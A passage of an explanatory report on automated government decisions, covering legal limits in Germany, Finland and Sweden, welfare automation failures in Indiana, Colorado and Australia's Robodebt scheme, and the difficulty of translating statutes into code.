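The design has drawbacks. People with tidy records get their money at once while everyone else waits, and those waiting may well include many of the people who most need help. Wrong grants also go out unchecked, and a claimant may later have to repay money she has already spent. An agency that gets many hopeless applications saves less, because staff must still refuse each one.

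Some licences are more dangerous to grant wrongly than to refuse wrongly. A mistaken refusal of a firearms licence deprives someone of a hobby or perhaps a job, while a mistaken grant may get somebody killed. Automating only the grants of such licences would be reckless. An agency might sensibly let software refuse applicants who are under age but leave every grant to an official.

### Three legal answers

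Germany has the strictest general rule. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act (LexMea, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*) lets an authority fully automate a decision only if a legal provision permits this and there is neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. A margin of assessment is the room that courts leave an authority to judge for itself whether a vague term fits the facts. One such provision (Gesetze Bayern, *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*) lets regional broadcasters issue fee notices automatically within the same limits. *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen* (Guckelberger, 2024) reports that most German states have adopted section 35a for their own authorities.

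The ban on discretion is narrower than it sounds. German courts normally decide for themselves what a vague term means, which leaves the authority no margin of assessment. "Reliable", as applied to a trader, is such a term, so the second half of section 35a would not stop software from applying it, even though doing so takes judgement. The requirement of a legal provision is therefore an important safeguard, because lawmakers must at least consider a type of decision before an agency automates it.

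Tax has its own rule in section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code, under which tax offices may assess tax entirely by automation unless there is cause for an official to deal with the individual case. In particular, there is cause when the taxpayer writes something in the free-text field that the return provides for this purpose. The University of Antwerp's *State of use of AI tax systems* confirms that a tax official checks what the taxpayer enters there. A risk management system also picks out returns for officials to check, though *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation* notes that the authorities keep its technical details secret.

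The free-text field is clever because it lets the person who knows what the form has left out send her own case to an official. It works only for people who fill in the return and realise that their situation is unusual. The woman in hospital never saw the form, so she could not have used the field. Guckelberger reports that German social benefits law also allows full automation where there is no reason for an official to handle the case, and lets the administration decide whether to automate.

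Under Finland's 2023 law, the authority decides what needs judgement, but must do so in advance. Software may decide a matter if the authority has found that nothing in it requires case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. In a sickness benefit case, an official could assess the claimant's capacity for work and the software could do the rest. German authorities can divide the work in the same way, because section 35a restricts only fully automated decisions.

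The Finnish authority must also write the processing rules beforehand, on the basis of the applicable law, and make a formal decision to deploy the system. Anyone who later asks which officials are liable can start from that decision. Because the rules must be written in advance, a learned model cannot decide cases. Vainio, Hämäläinen and Rautiola (2020) summarise the responses to an earlier consultation in *Bedömningspromemoria om behovet av att reglera den allmänna lagstiftningen*. Many respondents welcomed excluding AI, at least at first, while others thought this too restrictive and wanted a law that did not depend on the technology.

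Since 2017, Sweden's Administrative Procedures Act has allowed authorities to make decisions automatically, without listing which ones. Enqvist explains that the limits come from the ordinary requirements that a decision be lawful and, where the law demands it, include reasons. Agencies therefore decide for themselves which decisions to automate, and Swedish auditors have examined how well they do this.

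### What the Swedish auditors found

The Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020) combined a survey of agencies with a closer study of three processes: parental benefit, income tax for private individuals, and learner driver permits. The 13 agencies that answered made 148 million decisions in 2019, of which 121 million (about 82%) were fully automated. None of the decisions used AI.

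People got decisions faster, and administrative costs fell in all three processes, but the auditors could establish that automation had caused the saving only for parental benefit. Treatment also became somewhat more equal, because every case went through the same automatic checks and the same criteria determined which cases staff would examine. However, staff did not always treat similar cases alike.

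The auditors were much less satisfied with the agencies' controls. Staff did not adequately check cases with a high risk of fraud or error, and the agencies did little to find out whether their fully automated decisions were correct. Some decisions lacked clear, readable documentation, and the auditors told the Tax Agency to clarify who was responsible for its automated decisions. The evidence for speed is much better than the evidence for accuracy, since an agency that rarely checks its decisions can't know how many are wrong. Even so, the auditors suggested that the Transport Agency consider automating more of its work on learner's permits.

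The government gave parliament its response in February 2021, according to the Riksdag. Four years later the audit office, Riksrevisionen (2025), followed up all its performance audits from 2020 and 2021. Agencies and the government had dealt with more than seven in ten recommendations, but problems often remained. The follow-up covers many subjects besides automation, so it doesn't show whether the three agencies now check their automated decisions properly.

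The choice of cases to check has changed since 2020. The auditors had urged the Social Insurance Agency to continue introducing controls based on risk profiles. The agency also began using a machine-learning model to flag people for fraud investigations. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports that the agency discontinued the model after journalists exposed it in November 2024 and the data protection authority intervened from June 2025. An agency with simple entitlement rules can therefore still treat people unfairly when it decides whom to investigate.

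### Indiana's missing caseworkers

The best measurement of harm comes from the US state of Indiana, which hired IBM in December 2006 to help process claims for three programmes: SNAP, which pays for food; TANF, which gives cash to poor families with children; and Medicaid, which covers medical costs. Claimants had previously applied for and renewed their benefits with the help of a local caseworker. They now did so online or through a call centre, where they spoke to a different operator each time.

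The new system reached 59 of Indiana's 92 counties in three waves between October 2007 and May 2008, before the state halted the expansion because it was working badly. In *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, Wu and Meyer (2023) used the unfinished roll-out as a natural experiment, comparing the change in enrolment in those 59 counties with the change in the others, excluding the two most populous. The comparison is fair if enrolment in both groups would have followed the same trend without IBM's system. SNAP enrolment had followed the same trend in both groups for the previous 18 years, and although the financial crisis arrived during the roll-out, unemployment rose similarly in both.

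One year after the system arrived, enrolment was 15% lower for SNAP, 24% lower for TANF and 4% lower for Medicaid than it would otherwise have been. The Medicaid result is the least certain, because it is no longer statistically significant when Wu and Meyer allow for similarities between counties in the same roll-out region.

Among people who had been enrolled in all three programmes beforehand, TANF enrolment fell by 11.5% over three years while Medicaid enrolment hardly changed. Differences between the programmes' recipients can't account for the gap, because these were the same people facing the same call centres. Renewal frequency seems to explain much of it, since TANF families had to renew every six months and Medicaid recipients usually once a year. An agency that wants to limit the damage from a bad system could start by asking people to renew less often.

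The system affected applicants and existing recipients differently. New SNAP recipients in the IBM counties were poorer than new recipients elsewhere, which suggests that better-off applicants had given up or failed. At renewal, the people who dropped out were needier. Their earlier incomes were 7.9% lower, and their disability rates 5.1% higher, than those of people who left SNAP in other counties. Some people who lost benefits were probably not entitled to them, since Indiana's overpayment rate fell sharply after 2008 compared with the national rate. But this doesn't excuse a renewal process that mainly removed people in greater need.

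One case closely resembles the invented one in this report. According to the state's later complaint against IBM, a woman missed her renewal interview because she was in hospital with terminal cancer. She telephoned the call centre to explain but lost her benefits anyway.

Wu and Meyer's study cannot show how much of this was due to the software or to any other single cause, because all the changes reached each county at the same time. The state still made the final decisions on eligibility, so the software was not refusing people on its own. Wu and Meyer blame a combination of the loss of caseworkers who had helped claimants avoid mistakes, a new process that treated mistakes as a refusal to cooperate, and call centres that could not cope. Unprocessed documents piled up, and a single missing document could be enough for a refusal.

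To separate the effect of the software from the effect of losing caseworkers, a state would have to introduce the software in some counties and keep the caseworkers in half of those. Indiana came closest after it ended IBM's contract in December 2009, when it moved eligibility decisions back to local offices and offered more meetings with caseworkers. SNAP enrolment had already begun to recover around the time the state and IBM revised the contract, which suggests that better management of the same system helped. Four years after the system ended, Medicaid enrolment was still 2% lower in the IBM counties. Indiana's experience is strong evidence against removing help and tolerance from a process that claimants find hard. It is much weaker evidence about a benefit like the Swedish child allowance, where parents have almost nothing to submit.

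### How consistent are people?

A fair comparison also has to count the mistakes of staffed offices. Considine, McGann and colleagues (2022), in *Can Robots Understand Welfare?*, describe research suggesting that frontline discretion can in effect produce many different welfare programmes, depending on the client and the adviser. They add that claimants who can use an automated service at night need not travel to appointments or risk a penalty for missing one, and that some may find a website less humiliating than a job centre.

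Decisions can differ greatly between officials. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, found that Colombian asylum seekers in Miami's immigration court had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another. Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013), in *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, compared strict and lenient examiners in the American disability insurance programme and estimated that for about 23% of applicants, getting the benefit could depend on which examiner they were assigned.

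These figures are a serious objection to treating human decisions as the safe default. But they come from decisions about whether someone faces persecution or is able to work, which a rule engine can't make as the law stands. Software could remove the disagreement only if lawmakers replaced the open question with fixed conditions, and those conditions would produce errors of their own. Where the rule already depends on fixed facts, officials have less to disagree about, so automation probably improves speed more than consistency.

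Before deciding whether to automate, an agency can measure how well its officials apply the rules now. It could give the same few hundred closed files to several officials and to the proposed engine, and ask a panel to settle the right answer in each. If the officials disagree with one another more often than the engine disagrees with the panel, the case for automation is strong. The test would also show whether the engine's mistakes all fall on one group, such as people in hospital.

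### Licences, and three sample decisions

There is little evidence on automated licensing decisions. Sweden's automated decisions on learner's permits have been documented, but there seems to be no comparable evaluation for building permits, occupational licences or firearms licences. An agency planning to automate one of these has to rely mostly on evidence from benefits and tax, where the harm of a wrong grant relative to a wrong refusal is often different.

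The table applies the choices to three invented decisions: the disability rule from the hospital example, a tax penalty that the law waives for a good excuse, and a security guard's licence that requires the holder to be a "fit and proper person".

| | Stopping a disability benefit over an unreturned form | Charging a penalty for a late tax return | Granting a security guard's licence |
|---|---|---|---|
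| Fixed facts or judgement? | Fixed: two dates | Fixed dates, but judgement about the excuse | Age and training are fixed; "fit and proper" is judgement |
| Does the agency hold the facts? | It knows that no form arrived, not whether she is still disabled | It knows the dates, and the excuse only if the taxpayer gives one | It holds some records, but little about character |
| Which mistake is worse? | Stopping the payment of someone still entitled | Neither is grave if refunds are quick | Licensing a dangerous person, though a wrong refusal can cost a livelihood |
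| What may the software do? | Continue payments and send reminders; an official approves every stop | Charge the penalty if the taxpayer, when asked, gives no excuse; pass every excuse to an official | Check age and training; an official decides the rest |

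## Turning a statute into code

Once an agency has chosen a decision to automate, someone has to rewrite the legal rule as instructions a computer can follow. Legislators write for readers who can fill small gaps with common sense, so a programmer keeps running into questions the statute does not answer. The programmer's answers become part of the rule as it applies to people, whether or not the programmer had the authority to give them.

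### From a sentence to a set of tests

Take an invented heating grant, meant for people on low incomes who have nobody to share the bills with:

> A person who lives alone is entitled to a heating grant if her average monthly income in the six months before the claim did not exceed €1,000. A person who receives a disability benefit is entitled whatever her income.

The programmer starts by splitting the provision into conditions and deciding how they combine. Here the conditions concern living alone, income and disability benefit. The second sentence may remove only the income test, or it may create a separate entitlement. A disabled man who lives with his family would get the grant only under the second reading. The words "whatever her income" favour the first reading, but the sentence as a whole could support the second.

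The program also needs tests, set in advance, for the statute's vague words. For example, a limit of four nights a week could settle whether a woman lives alone if her adult son sleeps at her flat for three. The programmer can avoid choosing a test by putting the question "Do you live alone?" on the form, but then the applicant has to interpret the law, and she may have to repay the grant if she guesses wrong.

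Periods and rounding look more technical, though they can matter just as much. "The six months before the claim" may mean six months counted back from the day of the claim, or the six complete calendar months before it. The first reading is closer to the words. The second fits the monthly figures that employers report, and it stops people from picking a claim date that drops a well-paid month from the average. In pseudocode, which is a program written in half-English, the two readings differ only in their dates:

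```
Reading A: count back from the day of the claim
    start = claim date minus 6 months
    end   = the day before the claim date

Reading B: use complete calendar months
    start = first day of the 6th month before the claim month
    end   = last day of the month before the claim month

Under both readings:
    if "lives alone" is unknown or an income record is missing:
        send the case to an official
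    average = (all pay received from start to end) / 6
    if lives alone and (average <= 1000 or gets disability benefit):
        grant
    otherwise:
        refuse
```

Suppose a woman who lives alone and has no disability benefit claims the grant on 15 October. Her employer pays her on the tenth of each month, and paid her €1,300 in April and €950 in every month since. Under reading A, the period runs from 15 April to 14 October, her average is €950, and she gets the grant. Under reading B, the period runs from April to September, her average is €1,008.33 (€6,050 divided by six), and she does not get the grant. If the programmer had also rounded averages down to the nearest ten euros, her average under reading B would have been €1,000 and she would have qualified.

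The order of the tests makes no difference to this rule if every fact is known, but it matters when one test can end the process. The pseudocode checks for missing income records first, so it sends a disabled claimant to an official because of a missing figure that cannot affect her entitlement. Putting the disability test before that check would spare her the wait.

The program also needs a rule for missing facts. If it counts a missing month of income as zero, it will pay some people whose income is too high. If it treats the gap as a failed test, it will refuse some who qualify. The heating statute gives no basis for choosing between the two. Sometimes the application form shuts out eligible people before the program runs. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) describes Florida's online benefit application, which in 2005 had no option for a relative claiming on a child's behalf. State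 law let such relatives claim, but the website was the only way to apply, and staff could not overrule it.

Grimmelmann, in *The Structure and Legal Interpretation of Computer Programs*, proposes treating programmers and computers as interpreters, like lawyers and judges. The heating grant supports this comparison, but a judge who chose reading B would normally have to give reasons that a higher court could examine, while a programmer may leave no record of the choice except two lines of dates.

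### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested whether a rule as seemingly clear as a speed limit needs interpretation. Working separately, 52 programmers each wrote a program that issued mock tickets from the recorded speeds of one car on an hour-long commute, according to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability*. They were third-year computer science students at West Point, the American military academy, and had two weeks, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). The researchers asked one group to implement the letter of the law and another its intent. A third group worked from a detailed specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had reviewed.

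All the programmers had exact figures for the car's speed and the limit, but the number of tickets their programs issued ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Under the strictest programs, a driver could get more than 500 tickets in an hour, on a route where at most two police cars were waiting on any given day.

Part of the spread came from how much speeding the programmers tolerated. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that some punished every violation while others ignored minor ones, as the police usually do for the first five or ten miles an hour over the limit. But even following the letter of the law does not settle the count, because a speed limit defines which speeds are unlawful, not how many offences a driver commits by staying above it for ten minutes. Legislators never needed to decide this because an officer with a speed gun takes one reading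 and writes one ticket, but when a sensor records continuously, somebody has to decide how to count the offences.

The strictest programs were also over-inclusive. On hilly stretches the car exceeded the limit even with cruise control set exactly to the limit, so those programs would have fined a driver who was trying to comply. When the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, all but one said no, and she agreed only if she could build in an exception for herself. They apparently saw that the results were unreasonable once they imagined the programs being applied to them.

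The programmers were students with no lawyer to ask and no real drivers to fine, so the experiment measures how much a simple rule leaves open. It doesn't measure how often agencies' programs go wrong. It does reveal differences that ordinary operation would hide, because an agency uses one program for all drivers and nobody sees what the other 51 would have done. The researchers recommended a written specification and rigorous testing. They also warned against leaving choices about how to interpret a rule to outside contractors, because those choices need someone with rule-making authority.

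### Would lawyers help?

One possible remedy is to put a lawyer on the team. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) watched fifteen teams turn a passage of the US Bankruptcy Code into an online advice tool. Nine teams had only one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a legal expert, who was a second- or third-year law student with some professional experience. Each team had up to five hours and could search the internet.

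The passage lists debts that bankruptcy does not cancel. The teams dealt with three kinds: debts arising from fraud, family support such as child maintenance, and student debts. Student debts can be cancelled, however, if repaying them would cause "undue hardship". The researchers chose the passage because it has a clear part and a vague part. Nobody disputes that a court looks at each debt separately, but "undue hardship" is vague, and American courts use two competing tests for it. Many scholars think that clear law is safe to turn into code and that the trouble lies with vague law.

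Even on the clear part of the law, only two of the fifteen tools gave complete and correct advice to people with several kinds of debt. A mixed team built one, and a pair of computer scientists built the other. Some teams mistakenly thought that a fraudster could escape his debts by enrolling in school, and built that into their tools. Others thought that anyone who had ever paid child support was barred from bankruptcy, so their tools stopped asking questions at that point, and a parent with student loans would never have learned that a court might cancel them.

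Several of the law students explained the passage correctly to their partners. The errors arose when the teams turned it into a program, because most mixed teams worked from a written outline that often did not specify whether the program should stop or continue after a "yes". The programmers then treated the outline as final. When one law student pointed out a fault in the finished tool, his partner replied that any problem was with the questions. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing.

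The mistakes with "undue hardship" were different. Of the nine teams without a law student, six simply asked the user whether repayment would cause undue hardship, two copied a definition from disability law, and one dropped the exception, which made all student debt permanent. All six mixed teams recognised that the phrase was vague. One told users to consult a lawyer, and the other five applied a stricter standard than the courts do. Many of the law students replaced a judicial test about a "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people above that line. One tool asked users whether they would be unable to afford food, water or minimal basic necessities, whereas judges have allowed debtors some small recreation, such as a television or a pet.

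The tools would clearly have undermined the exception's purpose, which is to relieve people in hardship, by discouraging many of them from asking for it. The law students narrowed the phrase because they believed software needs sharp lines. But twice the poverty line is as sharp and as easy to program as the poverty line itself, so the technology did not require the stricter limit they chose.

The experiment had six mixed teams, far too few to show whether lawyers change the error rate. Its conditions resemble a weekend coding event more than a tax agency that has refined its software for decades, and Escher and colleagues caution against applying the results to large, well-funded projects. But only one of the mixed teams succeeded, which undermines the belief that a lawyer's presence is enough. In that team, the partners kept returning to the statute, and the law student asked what each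 program file did and wrote his final instructions as pseudocode with every branch included.

In the survey at the end, 15 of the 19 computer scientists were willing to let court clerks use their tool to decide real cases, but none of the law students were. An agency that relies on its developers to judge whether the code is ready may therefore get a confident but wrong answer.

### Colorado's wrong rules

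Colorado launched the Colorado Benefits Management System in 2004 to handle food stamps, Medicaid and other programmes. Citron found that it contained more than 900 incorrect rules between September 2004 and April 2007. State programmers had written the policy into decision tables, and a contractor, EDS, had built the engine that applied them to each case. So the state's own staff introduced these errors, and keeping such work away from contractors would not have prevented them.

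Many of the rules denied benefits to people who were entitled to them. The system refused Medicaid to women with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no law authorised. It refused pregnant women because they were "not in an approved facility", and it cut off food stamps for people with past drug problems, contrary to state law. A few errors wrongly granted benefits, such as food stamps for college students who did not work the required twenty hours a week.

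The system produced hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and benefit calculations. State auditors found at least one error in 72% of a sample of food stamp applications and 41% of a sample of Medicaid cases, though data-entry mistakes may have caused some of these errors. A newspaper reported the problem with cancer patients in May 2005, but the state did not correct the rule until March 2007. In the meantime, staff entered fictitious data to get the right result, much as Ontario's caseworkers did.

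Most of these defects contradicted the text of the law, unlike the choice between two readings of "six months", and a lawyer could have found them by comparing the decision tables with the statutes. In a review, the consultancy Deloitte attributed the wrong rules partly to programmers who had misunderstood the policy. Citron thinks this is hard to avoid, because few people know both programming and benefits law, and governments tend to use the same designers for many different programmes.

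### Rules that nobody debated

American administrative law has separate procedures for making general rules and deciding individual cases. An agency that makes a rule usually has to publish a proposal and invite public comment, while an agency that decides a case has to give the person notice and a chance to be heard. Citron draws the wider conclusion from Colorado that a programmer who changes a rule while coding it makes policy for everyone the rule covers, without a published proposal or public comment. The programmer also has no delegated power to make policy, and usually doesn't realise he is making any.

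There are two objections to this. The first is that American agencies may issue interpretative rules, which explain how they read a statute, without inviting comments, as Citron notes. Choosing reading B of the heating grant might therefore need no public procedure even if an official did it on paper. The second is Lipsky's point that front-line staff have always made unpublished policy, so software did not create the problem.

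Neither objection defeats the argument. Whoever writes an interpretative rule on paper at least knows he is interpreting, and a claimant's lawyer can read the rule and challenge it. A programmer's policy affects every claimant at once, whereas a clerk's private policy usually affects only her own cases. The objections do suggest that public procedure would serve two purposes. Where a statute allows more than one reading, as with "six months", it would give the choice some legitimacy. It would also help catch mistakes. Colorado's rule on cancer patients was illegal, and consultation could not have authorised it, but welfare lawyers reading a draft would probably have noticed the mistake before any patient lost her cover.

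Her proposed solution, technological due process, partly replaces the old adversarial safeguards with inquisitorial quality control, in which the agency looks for errors in its system instead of waiting for individuals to prove them one at a time. This suits defects like Colorado's, because a claimant at a hearing sees only her own case.

### Writing the law and the code together

In the approach known as rules as code, policy staff, legal drafters and programmers work on a new rule together and produce a coded version alongside the text. Officials in New Zealand tried this in 2018 in the Better Rules project. The advantage is that drafters can clarify the text before it becomes law. When the programmer asks which six months the heating grant rule refers to, the drafter can add the words "complete calendar months", and the legislature can see the choice and vote on it. The approach doesn't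 help with statutes already in force, which are most of what agencies apply.

It also carries the risk that ease of coding starts to shape the policy. Citron cites a report that technology specialists in Massachusetts dissuaded officials from adopting benefit policies that would be difficult and expensive to automate. The law students who used the poverty line were responding to the same pressure. Joint drafting at least makes that pressure visible, as long as the text prevails whenever it differs from the code, since otherwise any bug in the code would become law.

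Another remedy is a programming language that follows the layout of the statute. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes M++, a language that tries to implement the French tax code section by section and clause by clause. A lawyer can then check one clause against one piece of code, and after an amendment the programmer knows which piece to change. Ordinary software spreads a provision across many places, as in the Dutch systems that Zouridis and colleagues studied.

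The arrangement of exceptions is particularly important. American food stamp law limits unemployed adults without children to three months of help, with six exceptions that refer to further exceptions. Citron warns that a programmer may be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. Computer scientists designed the language Catala for provisions structured this way. Discover's *Programming Language Converts Laws Into 'Provably Correct' Computer Code* explains the idea behind it, that some legal text is so tightly prescribed that it already works like an algorithm. In Catala, the code for each article sits beside the article's text. The programmer writes the general rule and its exceptions separately, as the statute does, and the program reports a conflict if two exceptions apply and neither has priority. When Catala's designers coded the French family benefits, they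 found a bug in the official implementation.

Such a language would probably have prevented some of the bankruptcy errors, because the teams would have had to write down what happens after each answer. However, "provably correct" means only that the computer will carry out the code correctly. The code can still differ from the law. For example, a Catala program that set "undue hardship" at the poverty line could pass every proof.

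Publishing the coded rules before they take effect lets people outside the agency look for errors of that kind. In Colorado, much of the evidence for the 900 wrong rules comes from the state's own notes on its corrections, which outsiders saw too late. Publication is more likely to work for a large benefit with active welfare lawyers than for an obscure licence.

### Testing against the purpose

Programmers normally test whether a program does what its specification requires. That misses any error in the specification. Escher and colleagues exposed the faulty bankruptcy tools by inventing debtors with different combinations of debts and checking the advice each one received. An agency can do the same before launch, and can ask people who know the scheme to write the cases before they see the code. For each case they record the result that the text requires and, separately, the result that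 would serve the purpose. For the heating grant, the list might begin like this:

| Invented claimant, living alone without a disability benefit | Result under the text | Result that serves the purpose | What the agency does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has earned €700 every month | Grant | Grant | Corrects the code if it refuses |
| Earned €1,300 in April and €950 in each month since | Depends on which six months count | Probably grant, as her pay has been below the limit since May | Has an official with authority choose the period and record why |
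| Earned €1,100 a month until she lost her job last week | Refuse | Grant | Lets the code refuse, and refers the gap to policy staff |

Ordinary testing would miss the last two rows. They show the agency where the law leaves a question open or produces a result it wasn't meant to, before anyone is affected. They don't permit the programmer to depart from the law. The agency can rerun cases written this way after each change to the law or the software.

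Like any list of exceptions, the method depends on someone imagining the right cases. Old paper files can help, since they record what happened to claimants, including people in hospital. Testing also costs money, and Escher and colleagues note that government contractors often leave it out of their proposals to submit a lower bid. An agency that wants these tests should write them into the contract.

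### Language models as rule coders

Language models can also draft rule code from a statute, and the experiments with people suggest how an agency should judge the results. An overall error rate would be hard to interpret because it depends on who wrote the answer key. A model that chose calendar months for the heating grant would be wrong under one key and right under another. It makes more sense to score the clear parts of a law separately from the vague ones, as the bankruptcy researchers did. For the clear parts, the model should get the invented cases right. For the vague parts, the agency should check whether the model flags the choice of interpretation or makes it silently, as most of the human teams did.

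An agency could use models to repeat the speed-limit experiment for any statute with little effort. It could ask several models to code the same provision many times, run all the versions on the same invented claimants, and look at the cases where the results differ. Officials would then have a list of questions to settle. Agreement between the versions would be weaker evidence, because models that learned from the same websites may share a mistaken reading, just as several of the computer scientists copied text from law firms' blogs into their tools without asking whether it was reliable.

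## Choosing the data that stand in for the legal facts

A program can pass every test its builders write and still decide real cases wrongly, because the builders choose the facts in the tests, while the facts in real cases come from a database. The invented heating grant depends on whether a woman lives alone. An agency that checks the population register learns how many people are registered at her address, not how many live there. If her son moved out in May and never updated his entry, the program will refuse her the grant even though its code is correct.

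The register entry is a stand-in fact, meaning recorded data that an agency uses in place of the fact the law depends on. Agencies can't avoid stand-ins, since software works only from records. Some are excellent; a recorded date of birth, for example, is nearly always correct. Problems arise when an agency treats a record as proof even though it covers a different period or event from the one in the statute.

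### A year's wages in place of a fortnight's

Robodebt is the popular name for a system that the Australian government used between July 2015 and November 2019 to find and recover overpaid social security benefits. According to Whiteford (2021), a professor of social policy, its original target was A$1.7 billion over five years, from payments going back to 2010.

The rate of these benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, which recipients reported at the time. The government checked their reports against the wages that employers had declared to the tax office. As the Federal Court of Australia explained in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the system spread those wages evenly over the fortnights of the period under review. It then compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, that suggested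 an overpayment.

Suppose a benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150 a fortnight. A woman earns A$1,600 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the tax year. She then loses her job and claims the benefit for the other 13, when she has no income. She reports all of this correctly.

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| On the benefit? | No | Yes |
| Actual income per fortnight | A$1,600 | A$0 |
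| Averaged income per fortnight | A$800 | A$800 |
| Cut in benefit that the law requires | Not applicable | A$0 |
| Cut in benefit that averaging implies | Not applicable | A$325 |

Her wages for the year come to A$20,800, and dividing by 26 gives A$800 a fortnight. That is A$650 above the threshold, so the implied cut is A$325 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights this makes a debt of A$4,225. She owes none of it, even though the tax office's figure and the arithmetic are correct.

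Averaging can also understate a real debt. If a man secretly earns A$800 in each of his 13 fortnights on the benefit and nothing in the rest of the year, the law requires him to repay A$4,225. His average over the year is only A$400 a fortnight, so the system would calculate a debt of A$1,625. Because averaging can err in either direction, even an agency that cared only about recovering money would have had a reason to distrust it.

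People who stay on the benefit throughout can also be given a false debt. Suppose a casual worker earns A$2,000 in one fortnight and nothing in the next, on a benefit worth at most A$600 a fortnight. Her wages reduce the first payment to zero and don't affect the second, so she correctly receives A$600 over the four weeks. Averaging treats her as earning A$1,000 in each fortnight, which would entitle her to two payments of A$175, or A$350 in total, and so produces a debt of A$250.

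The average matches the real figure for anyone who earns the same amount every fortnight. But people often claim a benefit because their income has just changed. Justice Murphy, who wrote the 2021 judgment, thought it should have been obvious that many recipients have casual or intermittent work. He declared that a debt was invalid if the benefit depended on fortnightly income and the government's only evidence of higher income was an average of tax data. The government could still use averaging where there was evidence that someone had earned at a constant rate.

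### Who had to prove what

The average would have done much less harm if Australian officials had used it only as a reason to investigate, as they had once used mismatches. Parliament of Australia's *Data matching* describes the earlier procedure, in which an officer who noticed a discrepancy asked the employer for dated records of the person's pay. Under the new online system, the recipient had to explain the discrepancy instead. If she didn't, the averaged figure counted as her income and the difference became a debt. The government then took the money from her later benefits, tax refund or bank account, and also used private debt collectors.

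Normally a government that claims a debt has to show that the debt exists. Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* describes how the system in effect moved that burden onto recipients. Someone who received a letter in 2017 about work she did in 2011 might need payslips from an employer that had since closed. Not replying counted against her, as it does under the 30-day rule, although an unanswered letter is not evidence of what she earned six years earlier.

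Moving the burden of proof to recipients also made the error harder to measure. An officer who telephoned employers would soon have noticed how often the average was wrong. When recipients have to prove their income instead, the system records anyone who can't find their payslips as a debtor, so it looks more accurate than it is.

The fortnightly test was clear, so the law did not cause these problems, and the software did what the government had designed it to do. According to the same article, the department had used averaging before. The decision to accept an average as sufficient proof was new, as was the removal of the officer who used to check it. An office working on paper could have made the same decision, but it would have struggled to pursue hundreds of thousands of people.

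### Warnings and consequences

Whiteford criticised the averaging publicly in 2017. He recalls in Austaxpolicy that he thought at the time the agency couldn't possibly be doing it. That April, the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman published *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017), an investigation of the online system. The scheme continued for another two and a half years.

The government also had warnings that the public could not easily see. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), it continued the practice despite legal advice that relying on averaging alone was unlawful and despite numerous tribunal decisions rejecting it. Those decisions helped hardly anyone except the people who had appealed. *The Automated Welfare State* (2023) estimates that tribunals corrected only 0.05% of Robodebt errors.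 Then Deanna Amato, a recipient, brought a test case in the Federal Court, and the scheme ended in November 2019.

By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. In 2020 it cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, and the prime minister apologised. A class action was settled in 2021 for about A$112 million.

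A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the Robodebt scheme in July 2023. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the commission as calling the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". According to APRA's overview, *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the commission found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the statute's rules for calculating income.

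Several of the 57 recommendations by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) concern the choice of data. The commission wanted lawyers to examine the whole data exchange between the benefits agency and the tax office, and the agency to record the assumptions and data sources behind any compliance measure in the budget. If officials had written "we assume that recipients earn the same amount every fortnight", someone in the finance department might well have queried it.

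Evidence from the commission reopened the class action. In 2021 Justice Murphy had seen little to suggest that ministers and senior officials actually knew the system was unlawful. The new claim was for misfeasance in public office, which covers officials who know they are acting unlawfully or are recklessly indifferent to whether they are. On 23 June 2026 the court set aside the main 2021 orders and approved a further A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone pursued under the scheme. About 125,000 people had registered, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion, more than the government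 set out to recover.

### Booked flights in place of residence

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, used incomplete records, whereas Robodebt used accurate records of the wrong thing. HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, who must normally live in the United Kingdom, but it could not reliably tell when a family had moved abroad. It therefore asked the Home Office, the interior ministry, to match claimants against airline passenger data and flag anyone who seemed to have been away for 12 weeks or more.

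The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains the gaps in the data. Airlines send passenger details before departure, so the data show who intended to fly. Border control data on people leaving might have corrected this, but Britain doesn't collect them. The match also used only flights, so a family who flew out and came home by ferry appeared never to have returned. The same happened to people in Northern Ireland who flew back to an airport in the Republic of Ireland and drove across the border. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data* describes a family who booked a trip to Portugal in October 2023, cancelled it because of serious illness, and received a letter from HMRC two years later.

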